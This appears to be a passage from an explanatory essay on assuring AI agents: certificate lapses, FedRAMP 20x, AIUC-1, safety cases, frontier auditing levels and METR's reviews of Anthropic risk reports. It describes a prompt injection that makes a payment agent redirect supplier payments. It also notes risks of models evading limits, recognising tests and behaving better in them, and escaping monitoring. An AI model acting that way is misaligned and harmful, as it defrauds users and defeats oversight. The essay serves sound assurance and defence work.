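In April, only the test results clearly lapse, because they describe the old model and the new one could be better or worse. The company should repeat the tests before customers receive the new model. This takes fairly little work, since most of the invoices already exist.

The email tool added in June is more dangerous than the new model. A hidden instruction can now make the agent replace a supplier's bank details with a thief's, so that genuine payments go to the thief. Each payment can be below €10,000, so the limit can work as the certificate describes without stopping the fraud. A new tool should trigger a review of the agent's access and fresh tests in which the agent can use that tool. The company also needs to repeat the drill for cancelling credentials, because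 the email tool probably has its own.

In September the company has to repeat the April tests. A more capable model may also find ways around limits that stopped its predecessor, so someone should test the payment limit against an agent trying to evade it.

With annual audits, the January test results would have matched the product customers were using for only three months of the year. Some triggers are also outside the company's control, such as a researcher publishing a new attack or the model's developer changing the model without notice.

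*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that audit findings should list the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when one of them fails. Auditors would still periodically review slow-moving matters such as governance. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would monitor whatever changes fastest.

### Evidence that software can check

A program could list the payment agent's tools every hour and raise an alarm when a third one appears. In 2025 FedRAMP, the American government's programme for approving cloud services, began rebuilding its assessments around automated checks like this, an approach it calls 20x.

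A provider now shows that it meets a set of Key Security Indicators, each a security outcome, instead of describing each control at length. Knox Systems (2026) counts 56 indicators for low-risk services and 61 for moderate-risk ones. Under FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators*, the provider specifies which resources it will check, which automated and manual processes it will use, and how often each will run. According to AWS, automated checks had to cover at least 70% of the indicators in the second pilot, which would be 43 of the 61 for moderate-risk services. Both people and machines had to be able to read the evidence.

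That pilot ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026 and drew 14 qualifying submissions. FedRAMP (2026) approved the first group on 6 March and six more providers by 27 April. The first full certification for a moderate-risk service, now called Class C, followed on 2 November, according to FedRAMP's changelog. Participants liked no longer having to rush through paperwork just before an audit. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because FedRAMP was reviewing its own programme and restricted entry to providers that had passed the first pilot, AI services it had prioritised and a few other kinds of service.

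Continuous checks can also find failures that everyone has overlooked. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the AI developer Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content. Testing the classifier daily with a request it should block might have revealed the gap within a day, depending on the cause.

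The main objection is that software checks settings much more easily than behaviour. It can confirm that the agent has only two tools, but not what the agent will do with them. The company could also run its 299 invoices automatically, but the result would still depend on how well it chose them. Providers also write their own checks, and a badly written check can report success every day. Evidence taken directly from a system is harder to invent than the board minutes that Delve allegedly fabricated, but an assessor still has to read the code that produces it. In the pilot, assessors were unsure how deeply to test.

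Class C does address changes directly. Secureframe, a compliance vendor that took part in the pilot, lists reviewing changes for residual risk among Class C's five additional indicators. If the payment agent's developer had to meet this indicator, an assessor could ask for the June review and check whether anyone had considered the new tool for editing bank details.

### Standards with a short, fixed cycle

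AIUC-1, the standard for AI agents that the AICPA has combined with SOC 2, comes closer to testing behaviour. Its owner, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), updates it every quarter. Before an agent gets a certificate, an accredited auditor reviews its code, settings and logs, and it is tested with thousands of adversarial prompts, according to the audit firm Sensiba. Testing continues every quarter after that. The Cloud Security Alliance lets companies in its STAR register display the result next to their other certificates.

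With quarterly tests, a new model could go up to three months without an outside check, instead of almost a year under annual audits. Three months is also roughly how often a lab releases models. But fixed dates are still a poor substitute for testing whenever the model changes. If the tests took place on 1 July and 1 October, the payment agent's second new model would be in use for all of September before anyone outside the company tested it.

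A fixed cycle also makes it easier to tell how old a text is. NIST puts the year in the document number of its attack taxonomy, so a reader can see that a test plan based on the 2026 edition is out of date once NIST publishes a newer one. An AIUC-1 certificate should likewise name the quarterly edition it is based on, or buyers can't compare two certificates issued nine months apart.

AIUC writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for AI agents. Auditors such as Schellman collect and report the evidence. AIUC's founder, Kvist, told Fortune (2025) that insurance gives companies a reason to improve, much as drivers can get better rates for cars with airbags. AIUC also has a reason to be strict, because it may have to pay when an agent it has certified causes a loss.

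But AIUC earns money from certificates now and pays claims later, if at all. It could also respond to a risky agent by raising the premium or excluding certain losses, instead of refusing to certify it. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when issuers of securities paid for their own ratings and many ratings proved far too high. AIUC could address this concern by publishing how many agents fail its tests and how much it pays out on certified ones. The company launched publicly only in July 2025, so it can't yet have a long record of claims.

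### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a stated use. The developer usually writes it, and a regulator or independent reviewer tries to find weaknesses in it. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have used safety cases for decades.

For the payment agent, the main claim might be that a hidden instruction can't cost the bank more than €50,000. The argument could have four parts:

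1. The payment system limits the agent to €50,000 a day in total.
2. The agent can pay only approved suppliers and can't change their bank details.
3. Staff compare payments with orders every evening and would notice a false one.
4. Staff can then stop the agent before it makes any payments the next day.

The evidence would include a test of the limit, a list of the agent's permissions and records of the evening checks. None of it depends on which model the agent uses, so the argument would largely still hold after the change in April. It would fail in June, because the agent could then change bank details, which would make the second part false. Staff might also miss the fraud in the evening, since the payment would match a real order. Unlike a list of separate controls, a safety case therefore helps an assessor trace what a change undermines.

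Anthropic has published a similar argument about its models, as practice for possible future obligations under its safety policy. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but "not fully negligible" risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) notes that the argument covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, as well as future models within a specified scope. A developer can therefore decide in advance which changes to its models the argument will still cover.

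Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out its case on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) in eight numbered claims. One is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, and another is that harm from known misalignment is likely to be low. The report also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and so could behave better in them than in real use.

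The main objection to safety cases is that their writers start from the conclusion that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the team that prepared the aircraft's safety case had missed serious dangers, largely because everyone assumed from its long record that the aircraft was safe anyway.

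Another difficulty is that people know much less about how AI models fail than about how aircraft fail. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove cleanly, and that nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. She would rather have outside researchers investigate specific questions and publish their evidence than "verify" a company's argument. These problems are smaller for the payment agent, because the claim about €50,000 is precise and most of the evidence concerns ordinary software.

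### Auditing the developers of the most advanced models

The bank's supplier can test its own agent, but it can't see how another company trained the model inside it. *Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, proposes that independent auditors examine the developers of the most capable models. Auditors would check a company's safety claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at the whole company, including models that only its staff use, because these can also cause harm.

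The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can provide.

| Level | What the audit involves | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Considerable reliance on information from the company, mainly about one system | The best of current practice and the proposed starting point |
| 2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word and a wider view of its risks | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
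| 3 | Fewer assumptions and broader coverage | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Enough access and evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels could prevent a common misunderstanding of certificates. Readers can tell from "level 1", but not from "certified", that the auditors relied heavily on what the company told them.

The levels are still a proposal, and the two strongest don't exist. The proposal's co-authors include staff of AIUC and METR, which would probably have more work if developers adopted it. An auditor paid by a developer also has a reason to keep that developer happy. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends disclosure of financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, research into other ways of paying auditors, and a body that can discipline them.

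### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In October 2026, METR, the independent group that investigated the July break-in at Hugging Face, tried expert review without a control catalogue. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July 2026.

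METR's reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's risk report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed no conclusions in response to Anthropic's comments. A review based entirely on the developer's own document is probably no higher than level 1 on the four-level scale.

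The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

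How much a passing result can be trusted depends on the sensitivity of the methods. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a serious hidden problem, and the tests detect half of them and never raise a false alarm. Then 95 models pass, and 5 of those, or about 1 in 19, still have the problem. If the tests detected 95% of the problem models instead, only about 1 in 180 of the models that passed would have it. A developer that doesn't know how sensitive its tests are can't tell which of these situations it is in.

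The reviewers' reason for agreeing also affects how long their conclusion stays valid. If a model is safe because its safeguards work, a somewhat stronger model may be safe too, but if it is safe because it isn't capable enough to do serious damage, every substantial gain in capability requires a new review. A certificate that recorded only "low risk" would not show which reason applied.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was starting to receive access like that of Anthropic's employees. On 5 November, METR published two assessments based on much more confidential information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of 15 July was low, but said they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for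 AI that speeds up AI research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. METR's greater access therefore didn't give readers more evidence. METR could still publish its main conclusions and had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where another expert might disagree.

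### What expert review gives up

The October review was useful because METR could agree with Anthropic's conclusion and still reject much of the support for it. METR could ask whether the company's monitoring of its models would catch anything, while an auditor working from a catalogue of controls might have confirmed only that the monitoring existed.

However, this kind of review makes companies hard to compare. A buyer who reads that Anthropic's report was far from adequate doesn't know whether a competitor's would have been better, or whether the competitor has published anything as detailed. METR has tried to fix this by assessing several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally between 16 February and 16 March. Asking the same questions over the same four weeks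 is a sensible compromise, although the answers still depend on what each company shares.

Reviews are also difficult to repeat. Two experts reading the same risk report may disagree, whereas two auditors testing whether a payment system blocks a €10,001 payment should get the same result. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, thinks evaluators should publish as much of their evidence and methods as they can, so that other scientists can judge their work. The redactions in November show how far a developer's commercial interests can limit what evaluators publish.

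The document under review may also change. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, and then a revised version that it received on 3 March. It published an appendix explaining how the two reviews differed. Publishing such an explanation is good practice. A customer who finds an old review online should check for a later one.

Cost is probably the biggest limit on expert review. The August risk report is 186 pages long, and few people have the skills to challenge it. Experts could realistically review a handful of frontier developers this way, but not every holder of the roughly 97,000 current ISO/IEC 27001 certificates. The bank's supplier would have to rely on a review of the model's developer and pay for cheaper, more standard tests of its own agent.

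### The costs of moving quickly

Faster assurance also creates problems, and assessors are among the first to face them. Certifiers had about a year to prepare for the 2022 edition of ISO/IEC 27001. FedRAMP released its combined rules on 24 June 2026 and updated them the next day, in July and in September. These updates were mostly corrections and clarifications, but assessors still had to read each one to know that. According to Knox Systems, the new rules become compulsory on 1 January 2027, so even FedRAMP allows about six months for the transition.

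Framework owners can reduce this problem by keeping the requirement stable and updating the tests. A requirement to "test the agent against current attacks before releasing a new model" could stay the same for years while someone else maintains the list of attacks, so assessors would only have to learn the method once.

Continuous assurance is likely to take a larger share of revenue from small companies than from large ones. If automating the evidence hypothetically costs €100,000, a company with revenue of €1 million spends 10% of it, while one with €100 million spends 0.1%. Real costs will vary a lot. But fast schemes can also remove barriers. The first FedRAMP 20x pilot was open to any cloud-native software provider, and providers didn't need a government agency to sponsor them. Small companies could save more if model developers shared their test results, as cloud providers share their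 audit reports, but each company would still have to test the agent with its own tools and data.

Speed can also give large companies more influence over the rules. FedRAMP opened 32 requests for comment between late April 2025 and mid-October 2026, or about one every two and a half weeks. A large cloud provider can employ someone to answer them all, but a company with 20 staff probably can't, and neither can most of the people whose data these services hold.

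A frontier AI developer may write the rules it is assessed against. In its August report, Anthropic measures risk partly against thresholds it set itself, two of which it has updated since its previous report. The changes may have been improvements, since a threshold written for older models can stop being useful. But a reviewer should apply the old and new thresholds and publish both results, so that readers can see whether the company passed because it changed the rule.

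These objections are reasons to be careful about which parts of a framework change quickly. A framework owner can update tests and lists of known attacks every quarter, with little warning, because a new test rarely requires a company to rebuild its product. New duties that do require rebuilding need consultation and a transition period, even if the technology has changed by the time they apply.

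### Questions to ask about an AI certificate

A buyer can judge what a particular certificate is worth without knowing which design is best. The questions below apply to a SOC 2 report, an ISO certificate, AIUC-1 and an expert review.

| Question | A useful answer | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| What is in scope? | The named product, its tools, and a list of suppliers that the assessor did not examine | Only the company's name |
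| Which model version did the assessor examine? | An exact version, with its settings and safeguards | "Our latest model" |
| What are the dates? | The date of each test and the edition of the standard | Only the date of issue |
| How did anyone test the product's behaviour? | The number and type of tests, the failures, and who designed them | "Thousands of tests", with no results |
| What triggers reassessment? | Named events, such as a new model, a new tool or a serious incident, each with a deadline | "We review it annually" |
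| Who paid, and who could change the report? | The assessor's financial ties and any right to veto or redact | No answer |

The bank should write the answer about triggers into its contract. It could require 14 days' notice of any new model or tool, the results of repeated tests before the change goes live, and the right to stay on the old version if those results are worse. In the example, the bank would have learned in mid-May about the tool for editing bank details, with time to refuse it.

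A regulator can ask for more than a buyer can, including the unredacted report and the tests that the product failed. It can also ask several companies the same questions in the same month, which would make their answers easier to compare. If a supplier can't say which model version its certificate is based on, a buyer or regulator should treat the certificate as evidence about the company's general management and ask for separate tests of the product in use today.
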